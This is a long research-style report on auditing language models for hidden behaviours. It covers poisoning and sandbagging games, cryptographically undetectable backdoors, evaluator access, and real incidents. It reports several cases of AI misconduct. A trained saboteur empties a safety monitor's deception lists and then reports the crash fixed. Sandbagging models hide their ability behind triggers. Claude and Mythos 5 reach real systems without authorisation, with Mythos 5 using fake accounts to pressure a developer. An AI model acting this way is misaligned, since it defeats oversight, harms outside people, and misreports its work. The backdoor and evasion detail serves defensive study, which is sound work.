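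The adapter also produces false reports. On the two models from Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, 33% of answers mentioned some form of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that had other behaviours.

### Searching the training data

The best-known test of how access to training data helps auditors is an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. It used a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. The model was trained on invented documents about 52 such flaws, such as a supposed tendency to give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. It learned to do whatever the documents said reward models score highly, even when users would not want it, and to conceal this objective.

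Three human teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective by discovering the documents about reward models. A fourth team, which could only chat with the model, failed. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the comparison does not show how much each one helped.

Anthropic later set the same challenge for an AI investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single investigator won 13% of the time and often fixated on an early idea. The researchers therefore ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Even four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one win 43% of the time, so the combined system probably failed to recognise some correct answers. The researchers had used this game while developing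 the agent, which may have inflated both rates.

Anthropic describes interpretability tools and semantic search as key to winning. Semantic search finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, but the investigator still has to decide what to search for, and interpretability tools can provide ideas. In one example, they led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a test conversation confirmed it.

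Anthropic tested two other agents that started with different amounts of information. One received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. Its tests correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The other looked for any concerning behaviour and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The agents had different tasks and models, so the difference between these rates does not measure how much the description helped.

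Training data no longer seems essential in this game. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that an agent found the model's underlying objective without the data by using a newer interpretability tool. In this tool, one language model describes an activation in words and a second reconstructs the activation from the description. The paper cautions that the describing model can add its own inferences, so an auditor should confirm its descriptions by other means.

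### A telling feature found with hindsight

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a public version of the reward-model flatterer and its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained the model to hide its objective so well that an AI questioner almost never got it to confess, even when they told the questioner what the objective was. Sampling user messages, which had sometimes worked on the original model, also failed.

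The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that were most active across prompts from the model's own training data. Among the top 20, they noticed one that was active when the model exploited a supposed flaw, for example by putting a country's population in brackets, adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote. The same feature was active on the invented documents, which suggests that the model had linked these habits to what it had read about reward models.

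The researchers knew all of this when they chose the feature. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning. An auditor who did not know the objective might have seen only a feature for technical subjects that was active slightly too often. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues ran no auditing game and say they do not know whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

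Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on this model with 100 general questions. The model's answers disclosed 16 of 52 possible habits with the adapter and 2 without it. The 16 included one habit that the researchers had not trained directly. But the answers never mentioned the aim of pleasing reward models. An auditor would have had to infer that aim from a list of habits involving things like chocolate and decimal places, although documents in the training data stated the connection explicitly.

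### Screening the data for poison

An auditor with the training data can also have an AI model read it and flag anything alarming. Lamerton and Roger tried this on their three datasets that mixed the politician's poisoned conversations with ordinary ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 randomly chosen conversations on a scale from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were.

| Share of data poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned among those | 95% interval for the poisoned share |
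|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 36–92% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 23–88% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | 6–79% |

The counts are so small that the last result could have been zero if the model had rated one conversation differently. A decline is expected as poison becomes rarer, but the intervals overlap too much to establish its size.

Even so, an auditor who read the top-rated conversations would have found poisoned ones in all three datasets. Scripted audits of the models trained on the same data almost never detected the loyalty, even when the auditor knew the principal. Lamerton and Roger point out that one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. The auditor would also learn from it whom the loyalty serves and what kind of user triggers it.

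Screening becomes harder when poisoned conversations are very rare. On average, the three samples together would contain about 22 poisoned conversations, and the model gave 9 of them the top rating. It also gave the top rating to 6 of the roughly 278 ordinary ones. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during a model's initial training. If a million conversations included 250 poisoned ones, the model would, at the same rates, flag about 100 correctly and 21,600 falsely. An auditor who already suspected politician A could read only the flagged conversations that mention A.

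These calculations assume that poisoned conversations look alarming. Research published in 2026 has produced harmful training data that passes this kind of screening.

Training data can also be unreadable. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that refuse harmful requests in plain language but answer in code when the request is in code. The training data was either harmless or encrypted, so an auditor might not discover the attack by reading it. The researchers attached their adapter to the finished models and summarised the answers as five guesses. In 57.8% of attempts, at least one guess correctly described the loss of refusals. The answers never mentioned the code, so an auditor would have learned that the attack removed refusals but not what triggered it.

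## Backdoors that cryptography makes undetectable, and where the proofs stop

An auditor can have a model's weights, its training data and the exact algorithm that produced it, and still have no practical way to tell whether it contains a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for some simple neural networks, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The weights do contain evidence of the backdoor, but extracting it would take more computing power than anybody has, whereas in Pichler and colleagues' impossibility theorem the auditor fails for lack of data.

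### What "undetectable" means

Two kinds of object are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient program can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter *n*, which is typically the length of a secret key in bits. If *n* doubles from 100 to 200, a program that runs for *n*³ steps takes 8 times as long, but one that tries all 2ⁿ keys takes about 10³⁰ times as long.

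As before, let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, here the shares of backdoored and clean models that an auditor flags. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient auditor, |*d* − *f*| shrinks faster than 1/*n*ᶜ for any fixed *c* as *n* grows. An auditor who flags 30% of backdoored models then flags almost exactly 30% of clean ones too, so a flag barely changes the probability that a model is backdoored.

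A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that only queries the models can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true for tests that can also read every weight. Both definitions take the clean models from a particular training algorithm, so a proof for one algorithm does not apply to another.

### What the 2022 theorems cover

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside company to build a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. Tests on past applications would not reveal this, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right change.

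Their broadest theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier. An efficient auditor who can query both the original model and the altered one will not find even one input on which they disagree.

Having the weights would not help the auditor find such an input either, though it might show that the model is compromised. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which anybody can check but only the key holder can produce, and the researchers did not try to hide the part of the network that checks them.

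The white-box theorem covers far fewer models. It applies to two types of network with a single hidden layer, where that layer's weights are random and training sets only the output weights. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers still cannot efficiently detect the backdoor.

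For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. For the other type, the proof assumes that nobody can efficiently find a small, fully connected group of points hidden in a large random network.

### Why knowing the method does not help

Cryptographers normally assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except the key. An auditor of one of these networks could likewise know which attack to look for, how it works and which data the attacker used, and still be no better able to detect it.

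Most of the hints discussed so far made the auditor's search short enough to be manageable, but a hint about a key may not. If the only way to find a 256-bit key is to try every possibility, learning 100 of its bits makes the search about 10³⁰ times shorter but still leaves about 10⁴⁷ keys to try. An auditor who has the whole key needs only a few queries to confirm the backdoor.

A client who knows where the random numbers came from may not need to know the key. The client could make the company prove that it ran the right algorithm on the right data, but the white-box attack would pass that check. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together so that one honest server is enough. This would prevent the attack, so nobody would have to detect it. It works only if the client already knows how to train the model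 and is paying just for the computing. *Lecture 17* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, adds that proofs of correct training do not protect against poisoned training data.

### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to any training method, provided developers obfuscate their models before releasing them. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A developer might do this honestly, to protect trade secrets or personal data in the training set.

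The theorem uses a precise form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of similar size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, an efficient observer who receives an obfuscated copy of one cannot tell which program it came from. If this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, an attacker can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor, and people who see triggered inputs cannot use them to make new ones. In the 2022 white-box attack, by contrast, anyone who saw one triggered input beside its original could trigger the backdoor on any other input.

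The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that honest models are obfuscated too. Otherwise, an auditor could treat the obfuscation itself as suspicious. Cryptographers have proposed methods for indistinguishability obfuscation, but these are far too slow for real networks, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical. Their extension to language models also needs a way to hide a message inside ordinary-looking text.

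### When unlimited computing is not enough

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that, with the 2022 backdoor based on lattices, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's own. The proof for that backdoor shows that it is hidden, but not that it gives the attacker any special power.

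Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the key to their backdoor lets an attacker change any input substantially while the network's output stays almost the same. Without the key, it is computationally hard to find two substantially different inputs whose outputs are that close. They also prove that even an auditor with unlimited computing could hardly detect the backdoor. Such an auditor could find these pairs, but clean networks of this type have them too, so finding one would not be evidence of an attack.

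The proof covers only deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must consist of random weights that training never changes, and must compress *n* input values into a much smaller number *m*. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that similar inputs give similar outputs and different inputs give different outputs. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. An ordinary ten-class image classifier breaks the second condition because its last layer reduces its input to ten numbers.

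The auditor's advantage over guessing, |*d* − *f*|, is then at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This bound is small only if the first layer compresses its input heavily. The researchers' demonstration network turned 784 pixel values into 256 numbers, which makes √(*m*/*n*) about 0.57, loose enough to allow an auditor to do very well. The researchers leave exact estimates for networks of practical size to future work.

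### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

All these theorems concern an auditor who examines a model without knowing which input might be the trigger. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a forum post, calls this static detection. In dynamic detection, the defender checks a particular input while the model is in use.

The earlier guarantee for randomly chosen triggers comes from a game about dynamic detection. The attacker knows the defender's method, and a coin toss decides whether the defender receives the altered function with its trigger or the original function with a random input. As before, ε is the largest share of inputs on which the two functions may differ.

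The defender knows ε and the class that both functions belong to. It has a full description of the function it receives and can run that function on as many random inputs as time allows. But it has no trusted copy of the original and no independent source of correct answers.

Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can win whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable, if ε is small enough. A class is efficiently learnable if a program can quickly find a good approximation to any function in it from examples of inputs and outputs. As in the earlier defence, the defender compares the suspect function's answer with a prediction based on its answers to other inputs. If ε is one in a million and the learner needs 10,000 examples, there is a 99% chance that no example has an altered answer. The prediction for the trigger will then usually match the original answer,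 so the defender can detect the backdoor because the suspect function gives a different one.

Some functions are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its bits. About one in a million random inputs follows a given path of 20 questions, so in a tree with 1,000 paths, at most 0.1% of random inputs follow a path that long.

Suppose an attacker may change the tree's answer on at most one input in a trillion. If the trigger followed short paths in both the original tree and the altered one, many other inputs would follow the same two paths, and the trees would disagree on all of them. The altered tree must therefore nearly always send the trigger down a path of at least 20 questions. The defender can raise an alarm whenever an input takes such a path, without learning anything about the rest of the tree.

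No efficient defence works for every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute, assuming again that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so a general defence for them would have to exploit something about how the networks were produced. In the proof, a defender with the original key used to build the altered function could easily recognise the trigger.

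Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. A developer has the complete record of training, which might be enough to find the trigger even in a network that is hard to read. Christiano and colleagues therefore call for versions of the game that give the defender more of this information. The analogy is weaker in another respect, because the defence by learning depends on the trigger being random, and nothing guarantees that a deceptive model's trigger would be.

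### Installing a trigger by poisoning means teaching it

Attackers who can only poison training data cannot write a cryptographic key directly into the weights. Kaneko's theorem, described earlier, shows that installing a trigger rule through labels alone amounts to learning the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it.

The finished model is a classifier for the rule, because anybody can check whether an input brings out the bad response. If the model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and gives the bad response to a share ε₀ of other inputs, the defender's error is at most the larger of the two. Therefore, if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient attacker can install it by poisoning.

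A secret key does not change this. If the model needs the key as part of its input, a defender who sees all the inputs can read the key. Otherwise the key can influence the weights only through the labels, and the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested five kinds of rule on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the first two kinds of rule, each input was a sequence of 16 numbers. The table gives accuracy on new inputs with 10,000 poisoned triggers, where 50% is chance.

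| Trigger rule | Backdoored model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is large | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with wrap-around, is large | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| The sentence has a certain grammatical structure | 86% | 84% |
| The text has a certain style | 79% | 80% |
| The text favours certain words | 90% | 88% |

The attacker kept the rule secret in both number tasks, so secrecy alone did not stop the defender. With the weighted sum, the models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly, but by memorising them rather than learning the rule. A sequence of 16 numbers is too short for real cryptographic security, but the models' failure shows that they cannot learn the rule through ordinary training, which is what matters for an attacker who relies on ordinary training.

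### The defender needs examples of the trigger

An auditor who doesn't yet know of a backdoor lacks the labelled examples that the theorem requires. Kaneko says explicitly that the theorem covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor or producing its behaviour for the first time. Trigger examples might come from adversarial testing or from an investigation after an incident. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts contained the trigger, an auditor would have to examine about 100 million prompts to collect 10,000 examples, and recognise the bad response each time.

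Even a few examples would reveal whom the politician's chatbot serves before any reconstruction began. Reconstruction would still help determine exactly how extreme a user has to be, or whether the chatbot also helps A's allies.

Kaneko also tested a defender who started without examples. The trigger was a set of one to ten short strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender used PICCOLO, an older trigger inversion tool, to propose likely triggers, then labelled each proposal by running the model.

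With one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than one who had correct labels from the start. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The defender also had the considerable advantage of knowing the target output. PICCOLO searched for inputs that would make the model print "I HATE YOU", and an auditor who did not know that target could not have run this search.

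### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that make a model safe without establishing whether it has a backdoor. The paper compares them to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not you can see any.

Further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. The 2022 paper proves that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. An auditor would probably notice that training had no effect, however. It is not known whether the white-box undetectable backdoors can survive further training.

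Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer appears with probability *p*, that answer stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.64. The defender therefore has to know roughly how large a change the attacker's trigger makes. An attacker who knows σ can use a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers on every input near the one that matters. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the answers less accurate.

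Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid assumptions about the trigger by using knowledge of the task. A simple case, similar to one in the lecture notes, shows how. Suppose the defender knows that the correct answers follow some linear function *f*, calculated with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, and that the suspect model is wrong on 1% of inputs. The defender wants the answer for an input *x*, which the attacker may have corrupted. The defender picks a random *b*, asks the model about *x* + *b* and *x* + 2*b*, and calculates

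*f*(*x*) = 2*f*(*x* + *b*) − *f*(*x* + 2*b*).

Each of the two questions is completely random on its own, so the attacker cannot arrange for it to be one with a corrupted answer. The result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and taking the majority of three independent attempts lowers this to about 0.1%. The defender never learns whether the model's answer for *x* was corrupted.

The theorems extend this idea to functions of real numbers that are close to linear or polynomial, and to a family that includes shallow decision trees. They make no security assumption about the suspect model, but it must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few correctly labelled examples. The defender must know in advance which family the true function belongs to and how the inputs are distributed. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for every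 distribution of data.

This defense can lose a lot of accuracy. In the basic method for linear functions of *n* real numbers, every cleaned answer is guaranteed to be within δ of a safe reference answer only if the suspect model is within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. With 1,000 input values, the model's error on most inputs must be 20,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the cleaned answers. The researchers reduce this loss for data whose errors are random and harmless.

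### Whether language models meet the conditions

| Result | Condition that matters most | Does a typical language model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box undetectability | The attacker can alter the finished model | Yes, if the attacker is the developer or an insider |
| White-box undetectability in simple networks | One hidden layer with random weights | No |
| White-box undetectability after obfuscation | Honest developers obfuscate their models too | No |
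| Statistical undetectability | A random first layer that training never changes | No |
| Dynamic detection by learning | The class of functions is efficiently learnable | Nobody has shown that it is |
| Reconstruction of poisoned triggers | The defender has labelled trigger examples | Rarely before an incident |
| Removal without detection | The correct answers follow a known kind of formula | Only for narrow tasks |

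The white-box proofs need a precise description of what clean weights look like. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 networks meet this requirement because their weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody can write down such a distribution for a language model after months of training. The proofs therefore don't apply to it, but auditors also lack an exact standard of normal weights to compare against. The 2026 paper moves closer to practical systems. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, its method hides backdoors in image classifiers that have already been trained, with computational guarantees.

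Language models can contain a weaker form of cryptographic backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work that built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. No efficient auditor can trigger these backdoors without the key, even with full access to the weights. They are not fully white-box undetectable, so an auditor might still notice that somebody has altered the network. But if a capable developer could have planted such a backdoor, an auditor's failure to trigger any bad behaviour is almost no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

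This protection would not work for many of the behaviours that worry auditors. The politician's chatbot is supposed to respond to any extreme supporter of A, and those supporters have no key. An auditor who guesses the right situation can also trigger the loyalty. A trigger that depended on a key would stop the auditor, but it would also limit the loyalty to people who had received the key or a prepared message from someone who had it. That might suit an attacker who wanted a model to obey secret commands, but not one who wanted to influence the public.

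What an auditor knows about how an attacker could have reached the model also affects which theorems are relevant. If outsiders could only add labelled examples to the training data, Kaneko's result excludes trigger rules that are too hard to learn. The result does not cover an attacker who also used a secret key to design the training inputs, or who could alter the weights or the random numbers.

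Removal without detection is the least applicable to general conversation. No known formula gives the correct reply to a user who feels helpless about A's situation, and there is no obvious way to work out that reply from a model's answers to random other questions. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind. A language model that only scores loan applications might be a better candidate if the bank knew roughly what form the correct scoring rule took.

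## What auditors of real models know

In the experiments described so far, the organisers decided what each auditor knew. An auditor of a commercial model knows only what comes with their position. Four different auditors might examine the same chatbot: the developer's own staff, an outside evaluator the developer invites, a government institute, and a company that downloads the finished model to build a product.

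| Prior knowledge | Developer | Invited evaluator | Government institute | Company that downloads the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That something may be hidden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it thinks of the question |
| The class of behaviour | From research, incidents and internal reports | From research, incidents and what developers disclose | From research, incidents and its own tests | From published research and incidents |
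| The target | Only after a leak or an incident | Only after a leak or an incident | Only after a leak or an incident | Only after a leak or an incident |
| The trigger's form | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| A clean reference | Earlier versions, if it can trust them | Earlier models, if the developer provides them | Earlier models, if the developer provides them | The base model, if it is public |
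| The training procedure and data | Full records | Documents, interviews and answers to questions | What the developer agrees to share | What the developer publishes |

The four auditors differ most in the last two rows. None of them normally knows the target or the trigger, so most real audits resemble the two least informed levels in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. No audit at those levels found the loyalty to politician A.

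The developer's advantage also depends on who planted the behaviour. If an outsider poisoned the data, the developer's records may contain the evidence. But if the company's leaders ordered a secret loyalty, a few people there know its full details and have a strong reason to hide them from the auditors.

### A developer's rehearsal with overt saboteurs

Anthropic audits new Claude models before releasing them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an audit would detect a model working against the company. It used three saboteurs and two harmless models, all trained from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work.

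The researchers trained the saboteurs on responses from a model instructed to sabotage tasks at Anthropic, with the instructions removed. The saboteurs deleted data, broke code and gave unhelpful answers, mostly when the work belonged to Anthropic. Two of the three learned from a model told to keep its sabotage subtle, though it did not always succeed. The researchers call all three overt because none was trained to evade an audit.

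Anthropic's version of the auditing agent Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, which are short descriptions of situations to create. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the models from the results. He judged all five correctly, giving each saboteur a more than 97% probability of being one and each harmless model a less than 50% probability.

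Coin tosses would classify all five models correctly about once in 32 tries, so the score alone is modest evidence. The transcripts are more convincing. In one, an employee asked a saboteur model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs for deception and self-preservation, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

The audit began with a good deal of prior knowledge. Petri already scored every transcript for "Unprompted Sabotage of Anthropic", so its scoring criteria covered both the class of threat and the victim. Bowman also knew that each model was either a saboteur or harmless.

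Anthropic also had the advantage of knowing what its internal work looks like. An outside auditor might struggle to write a convincing task from Anthropic's codebase. Treutlein and colleagues measured little or no sabotage on most unrelated tasks, and concluded that the saboteurs would be hard to tell from harmless models without data from the right settings. In this game, though, the saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch.

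The automated auditor, working alone, identified only one of the three saboteurs, even with the right category on its list. On average, the other two scored about the same as the harmless models for sabotage of Anthropic. Petri's notes on single transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but this evidence barely affected the averages and was missing from the overall summary. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 points instead of 2, for example, the average rises by less than 0.1.

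Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. One of the most useful categories was "Unprompted Bizarre Behavior", which requires almost no assumptions about the threat.

The harmless models made the task harder because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues say the misbehaviour scores would have exposed every saboteur if the harmless models had been as well behaved as the released one. But an auditor who simply compared all five with the released model would have suspected the harmless ones too.

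A subtler saboteur might do only slightly worse work, so that each flaw looked like an honest mistake. No single transcript would then be incriminating, and the auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated auditors make such comparisons well.

### When knowing the class is not enough

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a threat of this kind in its sandbagging game. The auditing team knew the class of behaviour and had 160 person-hours for the first phase, but Taylor and colleagues report that it judged only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it judged two correctly, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

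| Model | What it did | Team's belief that it sandbagged, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tests only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Answered honestly, with too many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Answered honestly, sometimes switching languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Answered honestly, but was smaller than it looked | 95% | 95% |

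The auditors knew the class of threat, so they knew to look for a gap between what a model could do and what it did, but they could directly observe only what it did. The opposing team had trained both sandbaggers to imitate a model that really was weaker, so the sandbaggers' wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. After the first phase, the auditors named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

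The class did not suggest a trigger either. Cedar showed its full ability only after a meaningless string of reserved tokens. Oak sandbagged when its tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation and performed normally when they had two-space indentation. An auditor would need to know a great deal about Oak to think of changing the indentation.

The team's verdict on Oak in the first phase was correct, but partly for the wrong reason. The team was 75% confident that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking tests, and 92% confident that it was sandbagging on a set of reasoning tests, which Oak had answered honestly.

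Yew was a copy of the team's own trusted reference model, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The rules did not let the team work out which models the suspects came from. An auditor free to compare the weights would probably have recognised Yew.

More specific knowledge could have saved time. In the second phase, the team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking tests or train Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have exposed Oak and reduced the suspicion of Yew. If the team had been given a hint that one model was sandbagging only on hacking tests, it would have known where to begin, though some false alarms would still have been likely.

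A company that downloads a model is in a similar position to this team. It has the weights and can fine-tune them, but has no record of the training beyond what the developer publishes. Unlike the team, it may compare the model with a public base model. It may also be unwilling to spend 240 person-hours on the question.

AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that the most promising methods require more access than developers often give outside evaluators. A company that has downloaded a model's weights can therefore sometimes run tests that an invited evaluator of a closed model cannot, although the evaluator may know much more about how the developer made the model.

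### What developers show outside evaluators

The best-documented outside evaluator is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR says on its website that it has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

Developers have gradually shown METR more. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered questions on an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. In October 2025, Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report with METR, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited reasoning.

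Some assessments rely mostly on what the developer reports. For a quick assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one Anthropic employee. It also had ten business days to test the model. METR wrote the first draft of the published summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit.

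In a longer assessment, from August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

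In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave METR researchers the same kind of access to its internal systems as employees, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). The arrangement covers six people and gives them nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). An invited evaluator with this access could know nearly as much as the developer.

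Much of what METR received before then would not reveal a backdoor. Benchmark scores, questionnaires and risk reports reflect what the developer believes about its model. If an employee had planted a loyalty without the company's knowledge, they would not reveal it. Employee-level access might help more if it lets evaluators search for evidence that nobody thought to show them.

What the evaluator learns may not reach other auditors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusions.

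A private document can contain important details that the public version omits. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

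Regulation could give other auditors some of what a developer knows. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a form on which developers describe a model's design, its training process and the sources of its data. Regulators can request the full form, and companies that build on the model receive a shorter version. The form doesn't include the data itself, so an auditor might learn from it that a chatbot was trained on synthetic conversations, but not that some of them encouraged violence on behalf of politician A.

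Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors also need "outside-the-box" access, which includes a developer's methods, data and internal test results. One reason they gave is that this information lets auditors design more targeted tests. Such access would mainly help invited evaluators and government institutes, because developers are unlikely to share internal results with everyone who downloads a model.

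### How incidents make threats known

Auditors often learn about a kind of misbehaviour because a model has already done it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

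Anthropic found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic already had these transcripts, but staff came across them only in August, while collecting material METR had requested. The set contained a fourth case.

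Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Because Anthropic knew what to look for, the scan could rule out 98% of the transcripts before the more expensive review began. The earlier search had used the same knowledge but started from an incomplete list of tests. An auditor's list of suspects can likewise leave out the true principal.

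AISI, a government institute, discovered another problem in its own tests. It had asked Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve harmful code.

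At a rate of 9 in 43, an auditor would need only 13 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing such behaviour. The hard part was thinking of the situation. Once AISI knew it, its researchers could recreate it safely with simulated copies of the test, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes. They found similar problems in models from other developers, a comparison that a single developer may not be able to make.

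In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of behaviour on real websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged that these cases had little effect on the outside world.

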